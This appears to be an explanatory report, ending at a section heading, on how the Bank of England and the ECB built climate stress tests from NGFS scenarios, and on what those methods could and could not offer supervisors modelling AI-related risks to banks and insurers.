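# Climate stress tests as a precedent for AI risk scenarios in finance

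## Exploratory scenarios and the three climate exercises

A climate stress test is an exercise in which a central bank or supervisor estimates, or asks firms to estimate, what climate change and climate policy could cost banks and insurers. Supervisors had developed stress tests for recessions and market crashes. Between 2020 and 2022 they applied them to climate risk, which had little loss history, poor data, horizons of decades and models that experts disputed. Two of the largest exercises were the Bank of England's Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES) and the European Central Bank's 2022 climate risk stress test (the ECB 2022 test). Both drew on scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes shared climate scenarios. Central banks have since begun to ask how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the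 firms they supervise, and they face much the same problems.

### How an ordinary stress test works

A stress test estimates what a bank, an insurer or the financial system would lose in a specified bad scenario. Supervisors often use it to judge whether banks and insurers have enough capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Bank of England's 2017 test of seven large lenders shows the steps.

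The Bank of England first wrote a scenario in which UK output fell by 4.7%, unemployment rose to 9.5%, house prices fell by a third and the Bank's own interest rate rose to 4%. The lenders then estimated the effect on their loans and trading positions, and Bank staff compared those estimates with their own models and judgement. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2017) reports losses of around £50 billion in the first two years.

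Supervisors measure a bank's capital as the ratio of its common equity to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A recession lowers this ratio in two ways, because losses reduce equity and struggling borrowers make the remaining loans riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets. The ratio for the seven lenders together fell from 13.4% to 8.3%. The pass mark, which the Bank calls the hurdle rate, was 6.7% on average, or 7.7% once the Bank added the extra capital it expects of the most important banks.

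Barclays and RBS missed their stricter thresholds on the capital they held at the end of 2016, but avoided further action because they had raised their capital ratios during 2017. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, used the test to set buffers of capital above the minimum, which banks may run down in bad times. The UK part of the scenario cost banks 3.5% of their risk-weighted UK lending. A permanent buffer was due to cover 2.5%, and the committee set a second, adjustable buffer at 1% to cover the rest.

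All of this depends on history. The Bank could compare its scenario with the global financial crisis and call it more severe, because world output fell by 2.4% in the scenario and by 1.9% in the crisis. Loss rates on loans were the same in both. The method has limits even for familiar risks. In *The future of stress testing*, a speech on the Bank's programme, Nathanael Benjamin pointed out that Credit Suisse passed many stress tests and did not collapse for lack of capital.

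### Exploratory scenarios at the Bank of England

An exploratory scenario is a stress exercise that a supervisor runs to learn about a risk and how firms would respond to it. It has no pass mark and no direct effect on capital requirements. In 2015, the Bank split its stress-testing programme between an annual test of recession risk and a biennial exploratory scenario for risks that do not follow the financial cycle of credit booms and busts.

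The first exploratory scenario, in 2017, was partly about technology. The Bank of England asked the same seven lenders how they would cope with years of low growth and low interest rates while new competitors, many of them using financial technology, tried to win their retail customers. In the scenario, the gap between the rates banks charge on retail loans and the rates they pay on deposits shrank by around 40%. The lenders made projections to 2023. The Bank said explicitly that it wanted to know how the lenders would meet the demands of regulators and investors, not whether they would.

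Because the aim had changed, the Bank also handled the results differently. In the recession test, the published figures included the Bank's own judgement. In the exploratory exercise, the Bank corrected errors, published what the lenders had submitted and listed its doubts alongside. Although they were asked to imagine an upheaval in their industry, the lenders mostly extended their existing plans. They expected to earn a return on equity of a little over 8% by 2023 without major strategic change, mainly by cutting costs further than they already planned. The Bank thought that the new competitors might disrupt them sooner and more severely than they expected, and that the cost cuts might not be fully achievable.

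In 2019 the Bank examined liquidity, meaning whether banks could find enough cash in a severe and widespread squeeze. It paused the work when Covid arrived and published some findings in March 2021, according to the Bank of England's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*. The next exercise, the CBES, covered climate. It followed a smaller climate exercise within the Bank's 2019 insurance stress test and was the first in the series to put banks and insurers through the same scenarios. A system-wide exercise in 2024 added other financial firms and ran in two rounds, so that the Bank could see how one firm's forced sales or withdrawn funding would affect the others.

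In November 2024 the Bank of England replaced the 2015 framework. The recession test now takes place every other year, and exploratory exercises continue without a fixed timetable. The Bank said these exercises might cover emerging risks with little historical precedent, such as demographic change, climate change and the adoption of AI.

### The three climate exercises

Banks and insurers face two kinds of climate risk. Transition risk is the risk of financial loss from moving to a low-carbon economy. For example, a higher carbon price could wipe out a cement maker's profit and cause it to default on its loan. Physical risk is the risk of financial loss from the effects of a warmer climate, such as floods, storms and heat. Strong climate policy now raises transition risk but lowers physical risk later. Supervisors therefore used several scenarios, because no single one could capture both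 risks at their worst.

Supervisors also had to decide who would estimate the losses. In a top-down exercise, the supervisor collects the data and calculates the losses. In a bottom-up exercise, firms estimate their own losses under the supervisor's scenario. Parisi (2022) explains in *ECB Climate Stress Test* that a top-down exercise takes fewer resources, covers more banks and gives comparable results, but it includes only some portfolios and leaves out the banks' own views and how they would respond. The CBES and the ECB 2022 test were both bottom-up. The ECB called its version "constrained" because every bank had to follow a common method as well as common scenarios.

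| | NGFS scenarios | CBES | ECB 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Second set released June 2021 | Launch June 2021, results May 2022 | January to July 2022 |
| **Participants** | None: a public set of scenarios | 7 UK banks and building societies, 5 life insurers, 6 general insurers and 10 syndicates at Lloyd's of London | 104 euro area banks, of which 41 supplied loss projections |
| **Scenarios** | Several, including Net Zero 2050, Delayed Transition and Current Policies | Early Action, Late Action, No Additional Action | Orderly, disorderly and "hot house world" paths; a sudden rise in the carbon price; a flood; a drought and heatwave |
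| **Horizon** | Past 2050 | 30 years (2021–50) | 30 years for the three paths, 3 years for the carbon price rise, 1 year for each physical shock |
| **Balance sheet** | Not applicable | Fixed at end-2020 | Dynamic over 30 years, fixed in the shorter scenarios |
| **Use of results** | Common starting point for supervisors' own exercises | Learning, supervision and policy; not for setting capital requirements | Qualitative input to the annual supervisory review; no direct effect on capital |

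A fixed balance sheet is the assumption that a firm's assets and liabilities stay as they were at the start of the scenario. Under a dynamic balance sheet, the firm may change them, for example by lending less to oil companies.

The columns are similar because both supervisors began with the same three NGFS scenarios: an early and gradual move to net zero emissions, a move that starts late and has to be abrupt, and no new policy. The Bank then added more variables and more routes by which the damage could spread, while the ECB added short shocks of its own. The shared starting point made the two exercises easier to compare, but it also meant that a flaw in the NGFS models could affect both.

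The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) stated three modest aims: to size firms' exposures, to understand how their business models would suffer and how they would react, and to push them to manage climate risk better. The scope was also modest, since banks had to project losses on their lending, focusing mainly on large corporate borrowers, and could leave out their trading books. The participating lenders accounted for around 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. The Bank never meant to publish results for individual firms. Its *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) reported aggregate figures and repeated that the Bank would not use the exercise to set capital requirements.

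The ECB was at least as interested in whether banks could carry out a climate stress test as in the results. Its exercise covered 104 banks (ECB, 2022) and had three modules. The first was a questionnaire on how each bank approached climate stress testing, and the second collected data on each bank's income from 22 high-emitting industries and on the emissions of its largest corporate borrowers in them. The third consisted of loss projections, which only the more advanced banks had to supply, according to the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022). This spared the less advanced banks, but it means the loss figures come from the banks best equipped to produce them and leave out the other 63.

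Without a pass mark, supervisors could ask about 2050, and about warming far worse than the central forecast, without having to defend the answers as a basis for any firm's capital. It also lowered the stakes for everyone. The ECB checked banks' submissions less intrusively than in a regular test, reasoning that everyone was still learning. A bank that faces no penalty for reporting high losses has less reason to understate them, but also less reason to spend money on estimating them accurately.

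### Why AI raises a similar problem

A supervisor who wants an AI scenario today is in roughly the same position as the climate teams in 2020. AI has not yet caused a banking crisis that could be used to estimate a loss rate. A bank's loan files contain years of accounts for a software company or a call-centre operator, but very little on how either would fare if AI did most of its work. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve and spread differ widely, and economists disagree about the effects.

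The FPC has at least identified where AI risks might arise. It examined AI in the financial system in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed the FPC's four areas of concern in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

1. **AI in firms' core decisions.** Banks and insurers may let AI decide whom to lend to, or what to charge for cover. One firm's faulty model is that firm's problem. If many firms rely on similar models, they can misjudge the same risk at the same time.
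2. **AI in financial markets.** Trading systems that learn from similar data may all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd in this way.
3. **Dependence on AI providers.** Many firms may come to run on the services of a few suppliers, so that one outage interrupts all of them. UK law lets the Treasury designate such suppliers as critical and bring them under the regulators' oversight. As of April 2026 it had designated none.
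4. **Cyber threats.** AI strengthens attackers and defenders alike, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a legal summary of the FPC's paper, noted. The net effect on banks could go either way.

In April 2026 the FPC judged from the evidence that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system. It expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly.

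Two further risks don't depend on whether banks use AI themselves. The first comes from lending to fund AI investment. Technology companies have paid for most AI infrastructure out of their own cash flows and by selling shares, but Breeden reported that borrowing was rising quickly, with a material part of it from private markets. The more debt finances the build-out, the more a sharp fall in AI-related share prices would hurt lenders. The second comes from lending to companies whose business AI could disrupt. Early in 2026 investors sold software shares partly because they feared AI would undercut the companies' business models, and the worry spread to private credit funds, which had lent heavily to the software sector. The two risks can occur together or separately, because lenders who financed data centres would be hurt if AI disappointed, and lenders to the companies it displaces would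 be hurt if it proved very capable.

Economic disruption is the AI risk most like transition risk. In both cases, a bank loses money through its counterparties, the companies and people it has lent to or invested in, and a supervisor can examine the loan book sector by sector. The FPC's four areas fit the climate template less well. Flawed lending models and trading agents that act alike create risk inside the financial system, so the firms that would estimate the damage are also its source. An outage or cyberattack can stop a bank's payments for days without any borrower defaulting, and extra capital would not restart them. The Bank already uses a separate cyber stress test for such risks.

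Climate scenario builders also had some advantages that AI scenario builders lack. Emissions are measured in tonnes, physics links them loosely to temperature, and a single number, the carbon price, can stand in for a government's whole climate policy. AI capability has no comparable unit, and there is no accepted equation relating it to unemployment or defaults. The climate method therefore cannot be applied to AI just by renaming the variables. Each design choice in the climate exercises needs to be assessed separately to determine which were sound responses to ignorance, which were expedients that misled the people who relied on the results, and which worked only because of features that climate has and AI lacks.

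## How the climate scenarios were built

A bank estimating its losses in 2040 needs projections of figures such as energy prices, interest rates and steel output. For an ordinary stress test, central bank economists can write these projections themselves, using past recessions as a guide. A climate scenario also has to cover energy systems, land use and the atmosphere, and the NGFS (2021) judged that most individual institutions lacked the resources to do this. A group of climate and economic research institutes therefore built a common set of scenarios, with grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the ClimateWorks Foundation. The second set, Phase II, contained six scenarios and nearly 1,000 variables. The CBES and the ECB 2022 test used the same three scenarios from this set.

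### From a policy story to asset prices

The scenarios came from a chain of models, each using results from the ones before it. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the version released in November 2024. The chain had the same basic structure in 2021, though some settings have changed since.

Each scenario starts with assumptions about government policy. In the Delayed Transition scenario, for example, annual emissions do not fall until 2030, and governments then impose policies strong enough to keep warming below 2°C. The scenario's designers choose the target, the timing, how much policies differ between countries and how much carbon dioxide the world can remove from the air. They take population and economic growth from a "middle-of-the-road" projection that climate researchers share. In the Phase V version of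 that projection, world output rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. Most of the growth in the scenarios is therefore assumed before climate enters the calculation.

The modellers then feed the story into an integrated assessment model, which represents the energy system, land use and the economy together. Given a limit on emissions, the model calculates a low-cost way to stay within it, including which power stations to build, which to close early and how fast to switch to electric heating. It produces emissions, energy use and a carbon price for each region of the world. The NGFS used three such models, REMIND-MAgPIE, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and GCAM. The first two assume perfect foresight, so even a sudden change of policy would be anticipated. To make the change unexpected, the modellers solve the years before and after 2030 separately.

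All three models produce long-run energy prices, which depend on the cost of extraction and leave out short-term swings. They were not designed to produce an energy shock like the one under way when the Bank of England published the CBES results in May 2022. Fossil fuel prices were by then much higher than at the exercise's launch, largely because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

A climate model called MAGICC calculates global temperature from the emissions. Other models use that temperature to estimate local heat, drought and flooding. The researchers assume that these hazards depend on how warm the world is, not on when it gets that warm, so they can reuse the results for 2°C of warming in any scenario that reaches it.

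The next step uses NiGEM, a model of the world economy run by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. The NGFS added this step in Phase II, according to its technical documentation (NGFS 2021). NiGEM takes energy use and carbon revenues from the integrated assessment models. Losses from warming come from a damage function, an equation that converts changes in climate into lost output. NiGEM then calculates how far each country's output, inflation and interest rates depart from a baseline.

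Much of the result depends on assumptions that come from neither the energy models nor the climate model, such as what governments do with carbon revenue. In Phase V, governments spend half of it on public investment and half on repaying debt if the transition is orderly, and otherwise use it to cut taxes. Ju and colleagues report that, for a late transition, the modellers also add an externally set increase of one percentage point to the return investors require for two years, to imitate a loss of business confidence.

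NiGEM models whole countries, but banks lend to companies, so the Bank of England and the ECB did much of the work on sectors and asset prices themselves. The Bank expected a transition to cause the heaviest losses in industries whose supply chains emit the most per pound of value the industry adds. For cement, those emissions are more than ten times the average for the economy. The ECB set share prices and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) broadly in line with the carbon price's effect on each industry's output. It reasoned that a carbon-intensive company can pass on only part of its extra cost, so its profit margin shrinks and its debt becomes riskier.

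In the Bank of England's Late Action scenario, UK share prices fall by close to 20% and spreads on mid-rated corporate bonds widen by about one percentage point. The Bank still used past crises for a sense of scale, comparing the peak in risk premia with the global financial crisis and the loss of 1.5 million UK jobs with the recession of the 1980s.

### The carbon price as a summary of many policies

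The carbon price in these scenarios is a shadow price, meaning the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions, given the target. If the cheapest remaining way to cut a tonne costs $160, the carbon price is $160, which is roughly the level in the NGFS models by 2030 on a path to net zero in 2050. In practice, governments use a mixture of taxes, tradable permits, subsidies, bans and efficiency standards, and the carbon price represents their combined strength.

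In the CBES, the UK and EU carbon price starts at about $30 a tonne. With early action it climbs to just under $900 by 2050. With late action it stays at $30 until 2030, then rises steeply to more than $1,000, because the economy has to make the same cuts in less time. With no additional action it does not rise. A bank could use this one series to estimate how severe the transition would be for a particular borrower. For example, a company that emits a million tonnes a year would face up to $870 million in extra annual costs as the price went from $30 to $900, before it cut its emissions or raised its own prices.

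The summary leaves out which policies governments choose, though the choice can matter a great deal to a lender. A tax and a subsidy might cut emissions by the same amount, but the tax lowers a company's profit while the subsidy raises it. The Bank assumed that only half of the carbon price would become tax revenue, and said this was not a prediction of policy.

A carbon price alone was not detailed enough for housing, so the Bank of England also specified housing policies, which were much more useful to mortgage lenders. Under these policies, homes that could not reach band E on the UK's A-to-G scale of energy efficiency became impossible to sell from 2035, and the Bank told lenders in its *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) to value them at the price of their land. Other homes had to reach the best band they could. Moving from G to A cost £47,012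 on average, and the assumed subsidy was capped at £5,000.

### One source for two exercises

Both supervisors adapted the NGFS material for their own exercises. According to the ECB's *Macro-financial scenarios for the 2022 climate risk stress test*, the three-year scenario brought Delayed Transition's jump in the carbon price forward to 2022.

The Bank published output paths for 59 sectors that together made up the whole UK economy. The ECB's 22 high-emitting industries produce around 90% of Europe's direct emissions. The Bank rejected some NGFS assumptions. In the NGFS scenarios, nuclear power disappears because it is too expensive, but the Bank kept its share roughly constant because nuclear contracts are long and governments may want to keep some plants. The Bank also gave Early Action and Late Action the same 1.8°C of warming by 2050, so that any difference between them would come from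 the transition alone.

The stories and carbon prices remained broadly comparable. Firms in the CBES could look up missing variables in the NGFS database, provided these fitted the Bank's story. The sector figures were harder to compare. At the worst point of Late Action, UK oil, gas and metal mining produces 74% less than it would without climate risk. In the ECB's three-year scenario, EU mining and quarrying ends up around 30% below its baseline. Both figures derive from Delayed Transition, but they differ in region, time horizon, sector definition and point of comparison.

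The NGFS ran three integrated assessment models, partly to guard against bias in any one of them. Limiting warming to 1.5°C required net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 in two of the models and by 2060 in the third. The Bank of England, however, based its transition assumptions on REMIND-MAgPIE alone and its physical assumptions on GCAM alone. This was reasonable, because running every scenario through three models would have greatly increased the work for firms, but firms never saw how much the results depended on the choice of model.

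The later modelling steps had even less protection against error. All the macroeconomic results came from NiGEM, and Phase II used one damage function where the first set of scenarios had used three. An error in either would have reached every central bank that relied on those results. The Bank was also poorly placed to check the scenarios independently, because three of the Phase II scenarios' five lead coordinating authors worked there and Breeden chaired the NGFS group responsible for them.

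### The world without climate risk

Banks lose money on loans in any 30-year period. To isolate the losses due to climate, the Bank of England compared its scenarios with a counterfactual, a path for the economy with no climate risk. The Bank called this path purely hypothetical because some mixture of transition and physical risk is almost certain to occur.

| Output in 2050, compared with the counterfactual | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
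|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | −1.4% | −4.6% | −7.8% |
| **Euro area** | −1.2% | −4.9% | −10.2% |
| **US** | −1.6% | −3.8% | −11.2% |
| **China** | −1.8% | −5.3% | −15.3% |

These are gaps between two growing economies. In Late Action, the UK goes through a recession in which output shrinks by 2.7% in one year. Output is about 8% below the counterfactual in 2033, and then recovers part of the loss. In No Additional Action, the gap at the end is almost as large, but the UK has no sharp contraction, and growth slows to about 1.2% a year near the end. A recession bankrupts companies that might have survived slow growth, so the 2050 figures are a poor guide to loan losses.

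The Bank published the counterfactual for only some variables. Firms that needed others could extend the trends from years 6 to 10 of Late Action, when climate has little effect. For each sector, the Bank combined its path for the whole economy with the sector's average growth between 2000 and 2019.

The banks' projections for Late Action included about £110 billion of extra credit losses that they attributed to climate risk, enough to more than double their loss rates. This implies that they expected to lose less than £110 billion over the same period without climate risk. The climate figure is the difference between projections with and without that risk. Errors common to both cancel out, but an error only in the projection without climate risk would change the published figure by the same amount.

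The ECB instead compared its long-term scenarios with each other. By 2050, European output was 7% lower in the disorderly scenario than in the orderly one, and 8% lower in the hot house world. This approach avoids the need to model a world without climate change, but it doesn't show the cost of an orderly transition, because that scenario is the benchmark.

### What could stand in for the carbon price?

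A supervisor building AI scenarios would want a variable that has a unit, rises with the scenario's severity and can be converted into costs for individual borrowers, but no obvious candidate meets all three requirements.

AI capability is the natural starting point, but researchers usually measure it by scores on test problems, which a bank cannot convert into a company's revenue. *GATE*, an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead uses "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute has a unit, and spending on chips and research increases it. But a bank still could not apply it to a borrower, because a translation agency, for example, has no measure of exposure to computing power comparable to a cement maker's tonnes of emissions.

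Adoption, the share of companies or tasks that use AI, is more directly tied to a borrower's accounts, but it can help or hurt the borrower. An accountancy firm that adopts AI may cut its costs and take clients from a competitor. If every firm adopts it, the clients may keep most of the savings. A higher carbon price, by contrast, nearly always hurts a heavy emitter.

The share of firms that depend on one AI provider would be useful in an outage scenario. It works more like tonnes of carbon than like the carbon price, since it shows how many firms would stop together but not how long the outage would last. AI investment is measured in dollars and matters to anyone who has lent to a data centre. But heavy investment could come before either a crash or a period of very capable AI, and the two would hurt different borrowers.

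A better counterpart to the carbon price might be the cost of having AI do a piece of work relative to the cost of paying a person to do it. Like the carbon price, it could summarise many causes, including better models, cheaper chips and looser regulation. A bank could apply it to the revenue a borrower earns from selling that kind of work. But company accounts rarely divide revenue by kind of work, and each kind would need its own relative cost, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

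In climate scenarios, physics links emissions to temperature and rules out some combinations, such as rising emissions with a stable temperature. The closest equivalent in AI is the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power. But this is a pattern in past data, and it concerns performance on tests, which differ from the work people are paid to do. Physical limits on energy supply and chip efficiency can help a modeller set an upper bound on the computing power available in 2030, but the modeller cannot use them to predict what the resulting systems could do or who would lose a job.

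### A chain for AI, and a possible shared source

The table sketches a chain for one AI risk, losses on loans to companies whose business AI disrupts.

| Step | What it has to supply | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Story** | For example, AI takes over most routine customer support and software work within three years | A judgement, as in climate |
| **Investment to effective compute** | How much computing power developers can use, and how efficiently | Fairly good: spending and chips can be counted, though algorithmic progress is harder to measure |
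| **Effective compute to capability** | Which tasks AI can do | Lacking: models have to assume the relationship |
| **Capability to adoption** | Which tasks companies actually hand over, and when | Lacking: this depends on cost, law, trust and how fast companies can reorganise |
| **Adoption to sector paths** | Revenue, wages and jobs in each industry | Lacking: even the direction is unclear for some industries |
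| **Sector paths to defaults and asset prices** | Losses for lenders and investors | Partial: credit models can handle a fall in revenue, but they learned from recessions |

The climate chain has its best evidence in the middle, where emissions become temperature, and weaker evidence on policy at one end and economic effects at the other. The AI chain lacks evidence in the middle. A supervisor could still fill those gaps with stated assumptions, as the climate modellers did with business confidence. But three successive assumptions would then determine the loss figure, and the supervisor would have little basis for judging which set of assumptions was more plausible.

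*GATE* (2025), which Epoch AI calls an integrated assessment model, is one published attempt to build the first half of such a chain. The first of its three parts converts investment into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available to do them. The third converts automation into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI and can produce further growth. Users can vary the assumptions online, including how much computing power full automation would require.

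In *GATE*, displaced workers either all move smoothly into tasks that AI cannot yet do or all leave the workforce for good, depending on the setting. Neither setting is realistic, but a supervisor could use the two as the ends of a range for job losses.

However, the model lacks the detail needed to assess a bank's loan book. A single hypothetical planner makes all investment decisions to benefit one representative household, so there are no separate companies that could default. The model also does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, or routine from non-routine work, so it cannot show whether AI would disrupt a builder or a call centre first. Some climate models also use a planner, but the NGFS followed them with NiGEM, and supervisors then added sectors and asset prices. An AI version would need those later stages too.

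An AI scenario would also need a benchmark. *GATE* leaves out productivity growth from every source except AI, so productivity would not grow in the model without AI. A counterfactual built outside the model would have to remove AI's effect from investment and share prices that already reflect it. The Bank's method of assuming that each sector keeps growing as it did from 2000 to 2019 would also be risky, since that may not hold for an industry such as software. The ECB's approach looks more practical. A supervisor could use gradual AI adoption as the benchmark and measure how much worse outcomes would be if adoption were sudden or if AI fell short of investors' expectations.

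Central banks would need to share scenarios as well as a model, because two of them could use *GATE* with different settings and get results that nobody could compare. The NGFS made comparison possible by publishing a fixed set of scenarios, with the numbers for each in a public database. An AI equivalent would need the same. It would also need at least one rival model of how computing power leads to automated work, so that firms could see the models' results side by side.

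## Fitting long and uncertain horizons into a test

Even a well-built scenario has to cover a period that banks can model. The ECB's regular stress tests cover about three years, and banks have built their credit models to match. The worst physical effects of climate change would come after 2050, when borrowers will have repaid nearly all of today's loans. A three-year test would miss most of that damage, but nobody could check the loss figures from a 60-year test.

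Parisi set out the trade-off in slides on the ECB's exercise. A horizon of three to five years involves less uncertainty and is close enough to a traditional stress test to inform supervisors' decisions, but it misses the slow damage from climate change. Both supervisors dealt with this partly by front-loading, moving effects expected later into an earlier part of the scenario so that the exercise can capture them.

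### Bringing later damage forward

The No Additional Action scenario in the CBES ran from 2021 to 2050 but used the climate projected for the following three decades. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C when the exercise began. The Bank of England raised this to 2.3°C on the first day of the scenario, a level it thought plausible for the middle of the century if governments adopted no new policies. It also raised UK sea levels sharply that day. Warming then reached 2.5°C after ten years and 3.3°C after thirty. Met Office researchers found that rainfall like that of 3 October 2020, the UK's wettest day on record, could become ten times more frequent in the climate of the scenario's tenth year.

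The Bank also chose a severe temperature path. Climate models give a range of possible warming for the same government policies, and the Bank took the 90th percentile, which warming would exceed in only one case in ten. It did so because the range was wide and because the scenario left out effects that are hard to model, such as conflict and mass migration. The omissions are a weaker justification than the wide range. Extra warming raises projected losses mainly where floods and storms strike, so it does not help a bank assess borrowers in a country at war.

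The percentile implies a one-in-ten chance of 3.3°C of warming only if governments do nothing more, and only in the later decades from which the Bank took the temperatures. The Bank did not think there was that much chance of reaching 3.3°C by 2050.

The Bank of England told insurers to apply the future climate to their end-2020 books as an instantaneous shock rather than over 30 years, with no change in premiums or reinsurance. The ECB took a less drastic approach in its hot house world scenario, moving damage from 2050–80 forward to 2040 and 2050.

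Because of front-loading, the ECB's 8% gap in output between the hot house world and an orderly transition includes damage that would arrive up to 30 years later, as does the Bank's 7.8% loss of UK output. Both supervisors had a good reason to include this damage, because the costs of a transition come mostly before 2050 and much of the benefit comes after it. With the damage left at its real dates, doing nothing would have appeared to cost little. But the ranking of the scenarios then depended partly on how much later damage each supervisor chose to include. The ECB's disorderly path ended 7% below the orderly one, only one percentage point better than the hot house world, and a different choice could have reversed the order.

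A worse outlook lowers share prices at once, because investors value shares by the profits they expect. At the end of the Bank of England's No Additional Action scenario, UK share prices are just under 20% lower than they would otherwise be, and US prices 25% lower, because investors expect conditions to keep getting worse after 2050. In the Late Action scenario, the Bank assumed that investors would not foresee the change in policy. If they had, part of the fall in prices would have happened before 2031.

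### Sudden shocks to today's loans

The ECB also wrote short scenarios, which banks applied to their loans as they stood at the end of 2021. In one, it compressed the carbon price rise from the NGFS's Delayed Transition scenario into 2022 to 2024. The EU economy grew by 7.4% over the three years instead of 10.5%, but mining and quarrying shrank by more than 12% in the first year. Banks projected extra loan losses of about 0.73% of their risk-weighted exposures, and more than 2% in the worst-hit industries, such as oil refining and mining. For trading books, the ECB compressed the shock further, into an instantaneous change in prices.

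Of the other two short scenarios, one had severe floods strike Europe on 1 January 2022, and the other had a heatwave with drought begin on the same date. The ECB conceded that the date was unrealistic for a heatwave, but chose it so that banks could start from their year-end accounts and project only one year ahead. It based the heatwave's severity on NGFS estimates of how far heat would reduce workers' productivity in the period to 2050, and assumed that output would fall by the full amount within the year. Floods across the whole continent on the same day were improbable, but assuming them let the ECB test banks in every country with one scenario.

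### Why the timing of losses matters

A bank's annual profit is its first protection against bad loans, so £10 billion of losses in one year is more dangerous than the same sum spread over ten years. In the Late Action scenario, around 40% of the roughly £110 billion of extra losses came in the first five years of the transition. That is about £44 billion, or nearly £9 billion a year. The full £110 billion would have cost the banks less than £4 billion a year if it had been spread evenly over the 30 years.

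The comparison with Early Action also depends on timing. Total climate losses were 30% higher in Late Action. Mortgages accounted for much of the difference, because unemployment rose and house prices fell within the same few years in Late Action. Losses on corporate loans were similar in the two scenarios, but the Bank of England noted that they came much closer together in Late Action and so posed a greater threat to banks' profits and capital. A single 30-year total would not have shown when the losses occurred or which loans they came from.

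Banks were not good at projecting losses over 30 years, and the ECB found that they handled the three-year scenario better. They could run a three-year shock through their existing models, which were weak on climate but covered that period. Over 30 years, some banks projected rising losses that differed between scenarios. Others projected large losses in the first decade and then reversed them or held them roughly constant, with little difference between scenarios.

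The ECB advised readers to treat the long projections as a guide to the "direction of travel". It published a total in euros only for the three short scenarios combined, about €70 billion. Banks' figures were therefore least reliable for the decades when climate damage would be greatest.

### The NGFS short-term scenarios

In May 2025 the NGFS (2025) published its first short-term scenarios, which run to 2030. They cover both policy changes and extreme weather, and show the effects on individual sectors as well as whole economies. OMFIF's *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS' short-term scenarios* (2025) stressed that they are coherent pathways, not forecasts. There are four storylines:

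- **Highway to Paris:** the transition is gradual and driven by technology, and governments spend carbon tax revenue on green subsidies and investment.
- **Sudden Wake-Up Call:** governments that had delayed climate policy tighten it abruptly.
- **Diverging Realities:** richer countries pursue the transition while extreme weather hits other regions and disrupts supply chains.
- **Disasters and Policy Stagnation:** extreme weather strikes and governments adopt no new climate policy.

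A delayed and abrupt transition reduces world output by 1.3% a year and raises unemployment by 1.3 percentage points, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short term scenarios for central banks supervisors*. In the power sector, where companies need a lot of capital and borrow heavily, the probability of default rises by more than ten percentage points. That default estimate is much closer to what a bank needs for its loan book than a 2050 figure for national output.

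Scenarios for the near future, however, are quickly overtaken by events. About two weeks after the NGFS released its short-term scenarios, BBVA Research praised their modelling of combined weather disasters and of spillovers between regions, but judged some of the storylines outdated (*NGFS Short-Term Scenarios*, 2025). It thought the NGFS had overlooked how far countries' climate policies had recently moved apart.

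The ECB published its climate stress test scenarios in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and energy prices rose sharply during the exercise. In July it checked whether the scenarios were still up to date. The energy price shocks were still severe enough. The gas shock was about as large as in the ECB's separate analysis of the war, the oil shock was larger, and both exceeded the price rises up to June. The wider economic assumptions were more out of date, because the climate scenario assumed a growing economy and the war analysis assumed a protracted downturn.

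### How quickly AI losses could arrive

For a stress test, the uncertain timing of AI's effects is a bigger problem than their distance. Climate scientists do not expect 3.3°C of warming by 2030, whereas AI could disrupt a large industry next year, in ten years or not at all. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, described the scale and timing of future productivity gains as uncertain. It added that the share prices of AI-related companies depend on highly uncertain forecasts of long-term earnings.

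The risks also unfold at very different speeds.

| AI risk | How quickly losses could arrive | Closest climate device |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trading systems all sell at once** | Minutes to days | The ECB's instantaneous shock to trading books |
| **An AI provider fails, or attackers use AI against banks** | Hours to weeks | The ECB's one-day flood |
| **Investors lose confidence in AI companies** | Days for share prices, months or years for loans | The ECB's three-year carbon price rise |
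| **AI displaces workers and companies, which then default** | One year to several years | The ECB's three-year scenario, or the NGFS scenarios to 2030 |

The techniques used in climate stress tests best fit the slower AI risks. Job losses and defaults could unfold over roughly the period that bank models already cover, so a supervisor would not have to move events forward by decades. But share prices could fall well before any borrower defaulted, as software companies' shares did when investors sold them early in 2026. An AI scenario would need one timetable for markets and another for loans, with a stated assumption about how much investors foresee.

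The methods used in climate stress tests leave out too much when applied to fast-moving AI risks. In the ECB's trading-book shock, prices changed once and banks revalued what they held. If AI trading systems react to one another, the danger lies in the sequence of sales, which an instantaneous shock leaves out. The Bank of England's simulations of herding among AI trading agents suit this risk better.

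The one-day flood is a better model for an outage or cyberattack, provided that supervisors measure how many hours or days a bank's payments will be down, instead of the loss in collateral value they would measure for a flood.

The Bank's use of the 90th percentile would not work for AI, because no model produces a distribution of dates for AI capabilities the way climate models produce a distribution of temperatures for a given policy. A supervisor could survey forecasters and take the 90th percentile of their answers, but that would measure how much the forecasters disagree, and they might all be wrong in the same direction. It would be more honest to choose a few speeds, such as displacement over two years and over eight, without assigning probabilities to them.

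### A year-long exercise in a fast-moving field

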